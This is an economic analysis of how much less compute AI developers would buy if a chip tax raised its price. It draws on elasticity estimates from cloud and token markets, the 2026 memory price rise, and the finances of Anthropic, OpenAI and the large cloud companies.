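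With illustrative values of s = 0.7, σ = 0.3 and η = 1.1, a 1 percent rise in the price of compute leads developers to use 0.3 percent less compute per researcher. To produce the same output, they need 0.09 percent less compute and 0.21 percent more research staff. Their costs also rise by 0.7 percent. If they pass this on, customers buy 0.77 percent less, and developers need 0.77 percent less compute to serve them. The two reductions in compute add up to 0.86 percent, so ε is 0.86. If compute rose to 1.6 times its old price, developers would buy 33 percent less. The value of η matters most here because compute makes up most of the cost. As with chips, η should describe demand for the whole market and not for one company's product.

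The rule assumes that developers compete on price, can hire at the going wage and would double their output if they doubled both inputs. None of these assumptions is quite true of frontier developers, which also buy compute for models that may not earn anything for years.

### Estimates of σ at AI developers

For years economists had to assume a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) set it at 1 and then tested other values. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it from the behaviour of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could keep improving without more chips, which also depends on how well labour replaces compute. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year,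 and compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of compute.

Their main estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that developers can easily substitute researchers for compute. A second version of the model gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace compute at all.

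The main version assumes that researchers need compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. Developers spent a growing share of their research money on it, as one would expect if they were replacing labour with something cheaper. The other version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. Developers still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute for them.

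The estimate near zero is the weaker of the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that this assumption, which holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, could make the estimate badly wrong. The main estimate is not very stable either, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different measure of the price of compute. The table applies the Hicks–Marshall rule to each value, keeping s at 0.7 and η at 1.1.

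| Source of σ | σ | ε | Fall in compute bought at m = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier experiments | about 0 | 0.77 | 30% |
| Illustrative value | 0.3 | 0.86 | 33% |
| Raw compute, other price measure | 0.89 | 1.04 | 39% |
| Raw compute, 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 1.22 | 44% |
| Raw compute, main estimate | 2.58 | 1.54 | 52% |

The rows with higher values of σ probably overstate how much less compute developers would buy. Whitfill and Wu studied only compute used for research, while the rule covers all of a developer's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. Researchers can make a model cheaper to serve, but their work can't replace the compute needed to run it.

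A tax could still reduce research compute even if σ were zero for experiments. Suppose that compute becomes 1.6 times as expensive and a developer trains its next model with 37.5 percent less of it. Experiments at nearly the scale of that model would also use 37.5 percent less compute each, so each would cost the same as before the tax and the developer would have no reason to run fewer of them.

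### Short-run and long-run responses

Economists usually expect demand to become more elastic with time, as buyers find more ways to adapt. Researchers are one reason. Jensen and colleagues argue that developers can change how much compute they have more easily than how many researchers they employ. If the number of researchers is fixed for now and their pay adjusts instead, the Hicks–Marshall rule becomes

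ε = ση / ((1 − s)η + sσ)

With the same illustrative values, ε is 0.61 and developers buy 25 percent less compute, compared with 33 percent less once they can change their staff. The cut is smaller because developers with fewer customers bid less for researchers, and the lower pay offsets part of the tax. Developers therefore raise their prices less and lose fewer sales.

Funding can have the opposite effect, making ε lower in the long run than in the short run. A developer that has already set its budget for the year has an ε of 1 until it can raise more money, but its ε falls if investors then cover the extra cost. Whether they would do so depends on how much revenue they expect, which can't be derived from a formula for demand.

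Chips also last for several years, so the fall in purchases in the first year of a tax can overstate the fall in compute available for training. Suppose that developers own 100 units of compute and would have grown to 250 units in a year and 625 in two, and that no chips wear out in the meantime. If ε is 0.86 and m is 1.6, the tax reduces the stock they want to 167 units after one year and 417 after two. In the first year they buy 67 units instead of 150, a fall of 55 percent. In the second they buy 250 instead of 375, a fall of 33 percent. The first-year fall is larger because developers already own more chips, bought at the old price, than they would have bought at the new one. Training runs can use both old and new chips, and the total stock is 33 percent smaller in both years than it would have been without the tax.

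## What past price changes show about demand for compute

Memory and other data-centre parts became much more expensive in 2026, yet the large technology companies bought far more of them than the year before. Demand for AI was growing quickly over the same months, which can hide a large response to price, so the increase in purchases doesn't show that these companies don't care about price.

Suppose developers buy 100 units of compute one year at $1 each, and 150 units the next year at $1.15. The price elasticity of demand, ε, depends on how many units they would have bought in the second year if the price had stayed at $1. If they would have bought 161, the higher price cut their purchases by 11 units and ε is 0.5. If they would have bought 198, ε is 2. The recorded prices and purchases are the same in both cases.

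Economists call this the identification problem. It is severe for AI equipment because rising demand is a large part of why prices rose. The usual remedy is to find an "instrument", something that changed the price for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a new tax or a factory fire, and measure how purchases responded.

The effect of price on demand for compute is difficult to separate from the effect of quality, because customers send harder jobs to more capable models. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), requests from coding agents, AI systems that write software on their own, averaged 41,000 tokens in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while the price of a given quality of model fell. The paper's estimate of the price effect depends on the instruments used to isolate it. With instruments based on competition from DeepSeek and other recent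 rivals, a 10 percent price rise reduces tokens per request by only about 1 percent, a much weaker response than the raw figures suggest. With a larger set of four instruments, which fails a standard statistical test, the same price rise appears to increase tokens per request by 2 percent.

### Estimates from cloud computing

Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, looked for but did not find an estimate of ε for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that AI chips mostly perform. They needed one because they were studying whether cryptocurrencies whose miners do useful calculations save electricity, which depends on whether ε is above or below 1. The nearest evidence they found comes from cloud computing, where customers rent virtual machines, each a share of a server that works like a separate computer. Cloud rents cover buildings and electricity as well as chips,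 so an elasticity measured against them is comparable to one measured against the all-in cost of compute.

The oldest of these estimates is also the highest. *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* (Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, 2016) found that demand was modestly elastic for public cloud services but extremely inelastic for servers that companies bought or rented outright. Hull and Sattath give the cloud elasticity as 1.2, for Amazon's EC2 service in 2013.

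Neither result is a good guide to frontier training. Cloud computing was still fairly new in 2013, and a lower price could attract companies that would otherwise have bought their own servers. Such switching raises ε for the cloud without adding much to total computing.

The server result is probably too low. Jiang and colleagues note that IBM, Hewlett Packard and Dell had market power over their parts of the server market. Like Nvidia, they would have gained by raising prices until customers reacted. Customers may also have taken longer to respond than the study could measure.

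Hull and Sattath also cite two more recent studies, both with lower figures for the cloud. Jin, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Firm Inertia in the Public Cloud*, estimated average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines. These are own-price elasticities, which include customers who switch from one group to another, so the response to a general price rise would be smaller. But companies that are slow to rearrange their computing may respond more over several years than at first. One category of large customers had an elasticity slightly above 1. Frontier developers are among the largest customers, so this may be the most relevant figure in the study, though it also includes switching.

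*Reliability and Pricing in Cloud Computing* (Brand, Castillo, Lohani and Musolff, 2025) estimated an elasticity of about 0.5 in a market that offers both on-demand and spot machines. Spot machines are cheaper, but the provider can take them back at short notice. Customers in this market can change their use from one day to the next. A frontier developer with multi-year contracts for computing power has less flexibility until it negotiates the next contract, so its first response to a higher price could be even smaller.

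Other published values of ε are assumptions, and they conflict. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, expects demand for running AI models to be elastic because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, assume a value of 0.7 for AI computing in the United States, based partly on older studies of internet services. They also try 0.2 and 1.2, find that electricity use changes by no more than 5 percent, and conclude that price-based policies would have limited influence. But changing ε by 0.5 alters demand by 5 percent when the price changes by about 10 percent. Their result probably reflects small price changes in their scenarios, so we can learn little from it about a tax that makes compute 60 percent more expensive.

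### Estimates from the market for tokens

The best measurement from the AI industry itself is of demand for tokens. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many providers. For open-source models, which anyone can download and run, several providers often sell the same model at different prices. The paper uses 32,539 observations, each showing how many tokens of one model one provider sold on one day.

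A comparison across all these models gave an ε of 0.55. This is too low, because better models cost more and also attract more use. When Demirer and colleagues compared only providers of the same model, they got 1.08. When they also allowed for lasting differences between providers, they got 1.11, with an uncertainty range of about 0.7 to 1.5.

These figures overstate how much token use would fall if every provider's price rose. When one provider charges more, its customers can buy the same model from another, and OpenRouter's software often makes that switch for them. Demirer and colleagues expect the whole market's elasticity to be substantially lower in the short run. They think it could be higher over several years, because companies take time to decide how much to use AI.

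Demand for tokens affects training only indirectly, through η in the Hicks–Marshall rule, which is the price elasticity of demand for the services that developers sell. The earlier example used an η of 1.1, which now looks too high for the whole market in the short run. If η is 0.5 and nothing else in the example changes, the elasticity of demand for compute falls from 0.86 to 0.44. Developers would then buy 19 percent less compute when it becomes 1.6 times as expensive, instead of 33 percent less.

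The longer-run evidence is harder to interpret. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price that OpenRouter customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025. Customers moved to better models instead of spending less on each token, and they used many more tokens. Elastic long-run demand could explain this, but so could customers discovering more uses for AI.

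### The memory price rise of 2026

In early 2026, rising memory prices affected the large data-centre companies much as a chip tax would. Contract prices for DRAM, the main working memory in servers, rose about 95 percent in the first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). The market research firm TrendForce projected a further rise of about 60 percent in the second quarter. The two rises together would roughly triple the price in six months.

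In April Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company would invest about $190 billion in 2026, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices. At the old prices the same investments would have cost $165 billion, so Microsoft's costs rose by 15 percent. A 25 percent tax on AI chips, if passed on in full, would raise the cost of compute by about as much.

The elasticity, ε, depends on how much Microsoft would have bought if prices hadn't risen. The $165 billion is the value, at the old prices, of what it planned to buy after they had risen. Microsoft appears to have paid the whole increase, which suggests an ε near zero, but the $25 billion isn't enough to establish this.

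| If Microsoft's ε was | Without the price rise, it would have spent |
|---|---|
| 0 | $165 billion |
| 0.5 | $177 billion |
| 1 | $190 billion |
| 1.5 | $204 billion |

Earlier spending forecasts are a rough guide to what the companies would have bought if prices had not risen. Meta raised the top of its range for 2026 from $135 billion to $145 billion. It attributed the increase mainly to "higher component pricing this year, particularly memory", but also to the cost of land, power and skilled workers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised the bottom of its range from $175 billion to $180 billion, and Amazon kept its forecast at $200 billion. For Microsoft, the available comparison is the average analyst forecast of $152 billion. The next table assumes that all four companies faced Microsoft's 15 percent cost increase, and that the earlier figures included none of it.

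| | Earlier figure | April figure | Change in amount bought | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $152 billion | $190 billion | 9% more | −0.6 |
| Meta | $135 billion | $145 billion | 7% less | 0.5 |
| Alphabet | $175 billion | $180 billion | 11% less | 0.8 |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $200 billion | 13% less | 1.0 |

A negative ε would mean that Microsoft bought more because prices rose. More likely, demand for Microsoft's services was higher than analysts had expected. Growth in demand could have affected the other three companies too, in which case their true elasticities are higher than the table implies.

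The earlier forecasts may also have included part of the price rise, since memory was already becoming more expensive. If Meta had allowed for half of the rise, the $10 billion it added in April would have covered nearly all of the rest, and its implied ε would fall to about zero. Amazon's would stay at 1.0, because a fixed budget always implies an ε of 1. But Amazon may have secured its memory at lower prices or allowed for the whole increase from the start. In either case, it would not have had to cut anything, and we could not infer ε from its unchanged forecast.

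A shortage can also make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Microsoft expected to lack computing capacity until at least the end of 2026, so it probably wanted more equipment than it could get. Nvidia's forecasts implied that demand for its chips could fall by an eighth before it sold fewer of them. If Microsoft was waiting for a similar share of the equipment it wanted, a 15 percent price rise would have reduced the amount it was waiting for but not the amount it received, at any ε up to about 0.95.

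Companies also find it hard to cut back once they have started to build. Suppose a data centre costs $60 billion, including $40 billion for Nvidia equipment, and will be worth $65 billion to its owner. If the equipment becomes 25 percent more expensive, the total cost rises to $70 billion, and a company that has not yet started will cancel the project. A company that has already spent $20 billion on the building will still pay $50 billion to fill it, because the finished data centre is worth more than that. Spending in the year of a price rise mostly goes to projects already under way. Over several years, new projects account for more of the spending, so ε should rise.

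The memory shortage reduced purchases of personal computers. In April Microsoft expected its revenue from Windows licences on new PCs to fall by a high-teens percentage in the following quarter. It attributed about six points of that to a smaller PC market, as memory costs pushed up the price of computers. Data-centre companies kept increasing their orders while PC buyers cut back, but they may still have been sensitive to price, because their demand was growing and was one of the main causes of the shortage. A new tax would raise prices without any such growth in demand behind it.

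### Spending plans since April

Microsoft's forecast of its 2026 capital expenditure fell from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July and about $170 billion in October. Most of this drop came from an accounting change, not a delayed response to higher prices. In July Microsoft increased the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, which under accounting rules moves many of its future leases out of capital expenditure. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said the company's investment plans for the year were otherwise unchanged.

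That leaves a reduction of about $5 billion. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter that ended in September, less than analysts had expected. Hood said this was because other companies had delivered capacity late (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She added that demand still exceeded supply. Memory and storage remained expensive in that quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, but Hood did not give this as a reason for spending less.

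In October, Meta still expected to spend up to $145 billion, although its spending had pushed its free cash flow below zero. Herrera puts the combined plans of Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon at more than $700 billion, compared with $725 billion in April. Microsoft's accounting change explains $15 billion of the difference. None of this suggests that the companies cancelled or postponed much because of cost.

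Even a clear fall in purchases would not have proved that prices caused it. In the spring, TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments from 20 percent to 13 percent because of a shortage of small components, including chips that manage a server's power supply. Manufacturers had to wait 35 to 40 weeks for these parts and could not finish the servers, though higher prices and slower growth in shipments would normally suggest that buyers had cut back.

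### Chip rents and restricted chips

Rents for AI chips also rose in 2026. On vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their GPUs, rents for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips increased by about 15 percent over a few months. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) attributes the increase to general demand for AI. If that is right, customers rented more chips because their demand had grown, so the rents cannot be used to estimate how customers respond to price.

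Cheaper GPUs on the same marketplace offer a more promising case. Miners of a new cryptocurrency, Pearl, began renting them in large numbers, and the rental price rose by 38 percent. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* attributes 15 percentage points of this rise to the same general demand for AI that raised H100 and H200 rents, and the other 23 to mining. The part due to mining affected AI researchers much as a tax would. If a 23 percent price rise had led them to rent 10 percent fewer GPUs, their ε would have been about 0.5.

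The published figures don't show how many GPUs the researchers gave up. The share of cheap GPUs in use rose from 57 to 94 percent, an increase of 37 percentage points, and the paper estimates that miners used 37 percent of the supply. The estimate seems to come from attributing the whole increase to mining, which assumes that other customers rented as many GPUs as before despite the higher price.

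The paper also describes the market as having "near-unit elasticity", because the share of GPUs in use rose by 37 percentage points and the price by 38 percent. That comparison describes supply, since it shows how many idle GPUs went into use when demand and prices rose. Elasticity of demand measures how much customers cut back when prices rise. The arithmetic is also wrong, because a rise from 57 to 94 percent means that the number of GPUs in use grew by 65 percent.

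It is hard to estimate ε by comparing Chinese developers with American ones, because American export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy as well as pushing up the price of restricted ones. Suppose a Chinese developer pays 50 percent more for each chip than an American rival and trains its model with a quarter as much compute. If the price were the only difference, ε would be 3.4, far above any estimate from cloud computing. But the Chinese developer may also be unable to find more chips at any price, or it may have a smaller budget, rent chips abroad or use Chinese ones.

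A limit on supply can reveal ε only if the price rises until every buyer willing to pay it can get as many chips as it wants, and only if we know how many chips buyers would have bought without the limit. Neither condition is likely to hold in China. Smuggled chips carry a legal risk that their price does not include, and it is hard to collect enough of them in one place for a large training run. The premium on smuggled chips shows that some buyers value them highly, but the size of Chinese training runs cannot show how much less compute an American developer would use if a tax raised the price of compute.

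### A working range for ε

None of this evidence is good enough to give a single value for ε. A reasonable range is 0.2 to 0.8 for the first year of a tax, with 0.5 as the central value, and 0.5 to 1.5 after three years or more, with 1 as the central value. Both ranges describe how much developers' total compute responds to changes in its all-in cost.

The short-run range partly reflects the difference between total compute and new purchases. In the earlier example, where compute grows 2.5-fold a year, chips that developers already own make up 40 percent of the total at the end of the year. If purchases fall by 7 percent, as Meta's may have, total compute falls by only 4 percent. Meta's implied ε then drops from 0.5 to 0.3, and Amazon's from 1.0 to 0.6. These figures are weak evidence, but they are close to the lower cloud estimates. An ε of zero is unlikely, because every developer would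 have to cover the full price increase with extra money. Values above 0.8 are possible if most developers have fixed budgets and there is no shortage.

The long-run range is higher because developers can cancel data centres they have not started, sign smaller contracts and hire more researchers. Their customers also have time to change how much AI they use. The central value is 1, which follows from a fixed budget and also from the simplest models of investment and competition. The upper limit of 1.5 is above every cloud estimate, and most of those estimates include some switching that a general tax would prevent. The lower limit of 0.5 allows for investors willing to cover much of the tax.

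The table applies these values to a tax that makes compute 1.6 times as expensive, as in the running example.

| | ε | Compute | Total spending on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, low | 0.2 | 9% less | 46% more |
| First year, central | 0.5 | 21% less | 26% more |
| First year, high | 0.8 | 31% less | 10% more |
| After three years, low | 0.5 | 21% less | 26% more |
| After three years, central | 1.0 | 37.5% less | No change |
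| After three years, high | 1.5 | 51% less | 21% less |

The table extrapolates well beyond observed prices. The memory shortage raised Microsoft's costs by 15 percent, and a developer that can absorb a 15 percent increase may have to abandon its plans at 60 percent. If a smaller tax raised the cost of compute by 15 percent, the central values would imply 7 percent less compute in the first year and 13 percent less after three years.

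## How investors, revenue and competition pay for expensive compute

In the running example, developers with an ε of 0.5 spend 26 percent more on compute after the tax. ε can be that low only if someone supplies the extra money. Developers can seek it from customers, shareholders and lenders, and fear of falling behind a rival may make them more willing to spend it.

### A tax bill for Anthropic

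Anthropic is the easiest developer to study because it had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter (Cape Fear Advisors 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

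Four such quarters would cost $39.5 billion. In the running example, a 100 percent chip tax adds 60 percent to that, or $23.7 billion a year. This equals 35 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic's last funding round was its initial public offering, which raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all of that should have gone to the company, because existing stockholders were selling only about 3 percent of the shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed days before the sale. The money would pay the tax for more than three years if Anthropic's compute bill stayed the same, but the bill is growing quickly. In the twelve months after September 2026, $70.7 billion is due under existing commitments, mostly for compute,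 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| | Third-quarter rate, full year | Commitments due in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Bill before the tax | $39.5 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Added by the tax | $23.7 billion | $42.4 billion |
| Time the share sale would cover it | 3.4 years | 1.9 years |

Both columns probably overstate the cost in the first year. Chips installed before the tax are exempt and would still make up 40 percent of the total after a year. Some contracts may also fix the rent, in which case the cloud company bears the tax until the contract ends. Anthropic also rents chips that Google and Amazon designed, and a percentage tax on those is lower. If all its compute ran on Google's TPUs, with the multiplier of about 1.37 from the earlier comparison, the tax would add $14.6 billion instead of $23.7 billion to the $39.5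 billion bill.

### How much of it revenue could cover

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed the loss mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, along with $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its operating profit was about $2.5 billion, or 15 percent of revenue. A 100 percent chip tax would add $5.9 billion to the quarter's costs and turn that profit into a loss of $3.4 billion.

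A smaller tax would leave Anthropic with a profit. A 25 percent tax would cut its adjusted margin from 15 to 6 percent. The margin would reach zero at a tax of about 43 percent, assuming that Anthropic bought as much compute as before and kept its prices the same.

To afford a larger tax, Anthropic has to earn more from each unit of compute, either by charging more or by serving its customers more efficiently. Faster growth alone would not be enough. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. The tax would raise the third-quarter figure to 93 cents. If Anthropic then doubled both its sales and its compute, it would still spend 93 cents of each dollar on compute.

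Developers would find it easier to raise prices if they all had to pay the tax, but they have recently been cutting prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic's growth also slowed, from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

Anthropic's revenue next year depends heavily on whether its growth keeps slowing. Cape Fear Advisors projects $193.6 billion over the next four quarters if the third quarter's pace continues, and $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing. With the tax, the $70.7 billion of commitments would cost about $113 billion. At the lower projection, Anthropic would be $31 billion short before paying any staff. At the higher one, it would have $80 billion left, though it would probably have to buy much more compute to earn that revenue.

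### The losses investors already cover

OpenAI already loses far more, relative to its revenue, than Anthropic would lose with the tax. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), while its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). On an adjusted basis, it lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter (金融界, a Chinese financial site, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026). With the tax, Anthropic would lose about 20 cents for every dollar of revenue.

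The two companies' margins are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. But the gap is too wide for this accounting difference to explain. Investors still back OpenAI, which is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any public listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times.

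A tax would still test the patience of OpenAI's investors. Every $10 billion of compute the company used would cost $6 billion more, over half of its latest quarterly loss. Investors also have a new reason to doubt its forecasts. In October it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier, according to Landymore.

Anthropic has a large reserve because it has spent little of what investors gave it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand before the share sale. Including its credit line, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, and the share sale would bring this to about $228 billion. EconoTimes puts its commitments due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. A 60 percent increase would add about $271 billion. Anthropic could therefore pay the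 tax on its existing plans for several years, but not through the end of 2030, and only if revenue covered its other costs.

Anthropic's suppliers could lend it more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. A supplier with a high profit margin may prefer to lend a customer the money for the tax rather than lose the sale. If it lends on generous terms, it in effect absorbs part of the tax, as it would by cutting its price.

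### Cash and credit at the cloud companies

The cloud companies buy most of the chips that Anthropic and OpenAI use, so they would have to pay the higher prices first. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026 and more in 2027, when Fitzgerald thinks the total is likely to reach a trillion dollars. Amazon left its forecast at $200 billion in April, which looked like a fixed budget, but had raised it to $220 billion by July. The increase is some evidence against an ε of 1, though the cause could be growing demand rather than rising prices.

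So far the four companies have paid for most of this from their own income. Their free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capex, was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The twelve-month figure fell by $88 billion in the latest quarter, so another fall of that size would take it below zero. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in that quarter.

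Borrowing covers a growing share of the spending. Amazon has issued about $63 billion of bonds this year, Alphabet $45 billion and Meta $25 billion, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026). Together these equal about 24 percent of the three companies' planned capex. For the whole industry, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also cites a Federal Reserve measure of borrowing above $680 billion. That is about five times the 2023 total, by Moltzen's count in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (2026).

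If AI chips account for 40 percent of the four companies' capex, which is a guess, a 100 percent chip tax on their 2026 purchases would come to about $290 billion, nearly five times their free cash flow. Borrowing it all would increase the whole industry's debt issuance by nearly half.

AI companies could borrow to spread the cost of the tax. Suppose they spend $1 trillion in 2027, pay $400 billion in tax, and borrow the $400 billion for five years at 5 percent interest. They would repay about $92 billion a year. If they borrowed another $400 billion in each of the following years, annual repayments would reach about $370 billion after four rounds of borrowing and $460 billion after five, which is more than the annual tax. Borrowing could therefore put off most of the burden for only about four years, unless their income grew quickly.

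The largest companies still seem able to borrow on this scale. In the week to 3 November, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle disclosed plans to raise more than $131 billion in debt and shares, including an $80 billion credit line for Amazon, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). Google had announced in the spring that it would raise $80 billion for its AI build-out (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and told investors, "We can fund this plan," though he was referring to a plan without a chip tax.

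### Where investors and lenders set limits

Shareholders have begun to react badly to spending when revenue disappoints. Meta's share price fell when it raised its capex forecast. In October Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day, their worst one-day fall ever, and Amazon's fell about 7 percent (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Both companies were spending record sums, but both had missed analysts' forecasts, and growth in Google's search business had slowed to 12 percent. Microsoft was also spending heavily, but its shares rose about 4 percent after it beat forecasts and reported 48 percent growth in its Azure cloud business.

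These reactions do not isolate the effect of capex, but they suggest that investors tolerate it as long as revenue keeps up. A tax would strain that tolerance because it would raise spending without adding capacity that could earn revenue.

Lenders may be stricter. Brill (2026) argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine the pace of AI. He manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, so he knows the market but has an interest in presenting it as important. The large cloud companies' debts have grown by $365 billion since late 2024, and their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation by $323 billion, according to 中财网. Borrowing to pay a chip tax would raise their debts relative to their earnings. The same 中财网 article forecasts that the companies' combined free cash flow will bottom out at minus $200 billion in 2027. A $400 billion tax would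 triple that shortfall if they bought as many chips as planned.

The tax would also affect loans secured by chips, which lenders often accept as collateral. If the tax raised the price of a new chip from $100 to $200, used chips should sell for more too, because their buyers avoid the tax. The collateral would then be worth more, but only while the tax lasted, so a lender that expected a later government to repeal it would not lend against the full $200.

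Smaller cloud companies would reach their limit first. Cape Fear Advisors quotes an October post in which Elon Musk said that debt markets had almost completely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He predicted that many of the more than 200 firms that mainly rent out AI chips would fail. Musk is not neutral, since his company SpaceX competes with these firms for customers, and $680 billion of new debt suggests that the market is still open. He may still be right about the weaker borrowers.

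Anthropic depends on some suppliers that still need financing. Of its roughly $895 billion in commitments, about $214 billion is for arrangements that someone can still cancel or that depend on conditions, such as whether a supplier can find financing. Only $4.3 billion of that $214 billion falls due within a year of September 2026. If a tax made lenders refuse to finance these suppliers, Anthropic would lose little compute in the first year but a lot in later years.

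### Buying too little and buying too much

Developers order compute well before they know how much they will need. In April 2026, the press reported that some developers feared they had bought too little. That mistake can be expensive. In its third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute, about half of its compute bill, even though it cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

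Anthropic evidently preferred paying the higher price to running short of compute. This suggests that ε is low in the first year, but the company might have bought even more at the lower price, and it plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Under a tax, companies would have no cheaper new capacity to wait for.

In its filing, Anthropic describes too little compute as a serious risk. It says the market for compute is "intensely competitive" and that its main suppliers could put their own needs first because, as Forlini notes, Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI. Committing to too much compute is also a risk, because Anthropic would still owe the bills if customers left. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) focuses on this risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that buying compute too far ahead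 of revenue could ruin a company.

A simple model shows how a tax changes the balance between these risks. Suppose a developer must order compute a year ahead at $1 a unit, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 400 units. Each unit that customers use brings in $3, and an unused unit brings in nothing. The developer keeps ordering until the last unit has a one in three chance of being used, because its expected revenue is then $1. That happens at 300 units. If a tax raises the price to $1.60, the chance has to be 53 percent, so the developer orders 240 units. That is 20 percent fewer, which implies an ε of 0.47.

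| Revenue from a unit that customers use | Order at $1 | Order at $1.60 | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 250 | 160 | 0.95 |
| $3 | 300 | 240 | 0.47 |
| $6 | 350 | 320 | 0.19 |

The more a developer earns from each unit, the less the tax reduces its order. Anthropic took in just over $2 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third, which would put it near or below the top row. But that spending includes compute for research and training, which brings in no immediate revenue, so the compute that serves customers must earn more than this per dollar.

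Competition can move a developer down the table. If a customer it turns away switches permanently to a rival, the developer loses much more than the $3. If the full loss is $6, ε falls from 0.47 to 0.19. But as in the contest model, a tax on every developer weakens this motive to keep buying compute, because rivals also order less and may not have the spare capacity to serve the customers it turns away.

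### When the money is enough

The share of the extra cost that a developer can cover with new money determines ε. The table again uses Anthropic's compute bill of $39.5 billion a year and a multiplier of 1.6.

| Share of the extra cost covered | New money each year | Compute bought | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 37.5% less | 1 |
| A quarter | $5.9 billion | 28% less | 0.70 |
| Half | $11.8 billion | 19% less | 0.44 |
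| Three quarters | $17.8 billion | 9% less | 0.21 |
| All | $23.7 billion | No change | 0 |

Companies can afford an ε near 0 when the tax is small or recent. Anthropic could pay a 25 percent tax out of its adjusted profit. It could pay a 100 percent tax for a year or two from money it has already raised, and the largest cloud companies could pay it for longer by borrowing. These companies would have reason to pay as long as they were short of capacity and each unit of compute earned several times its cost.

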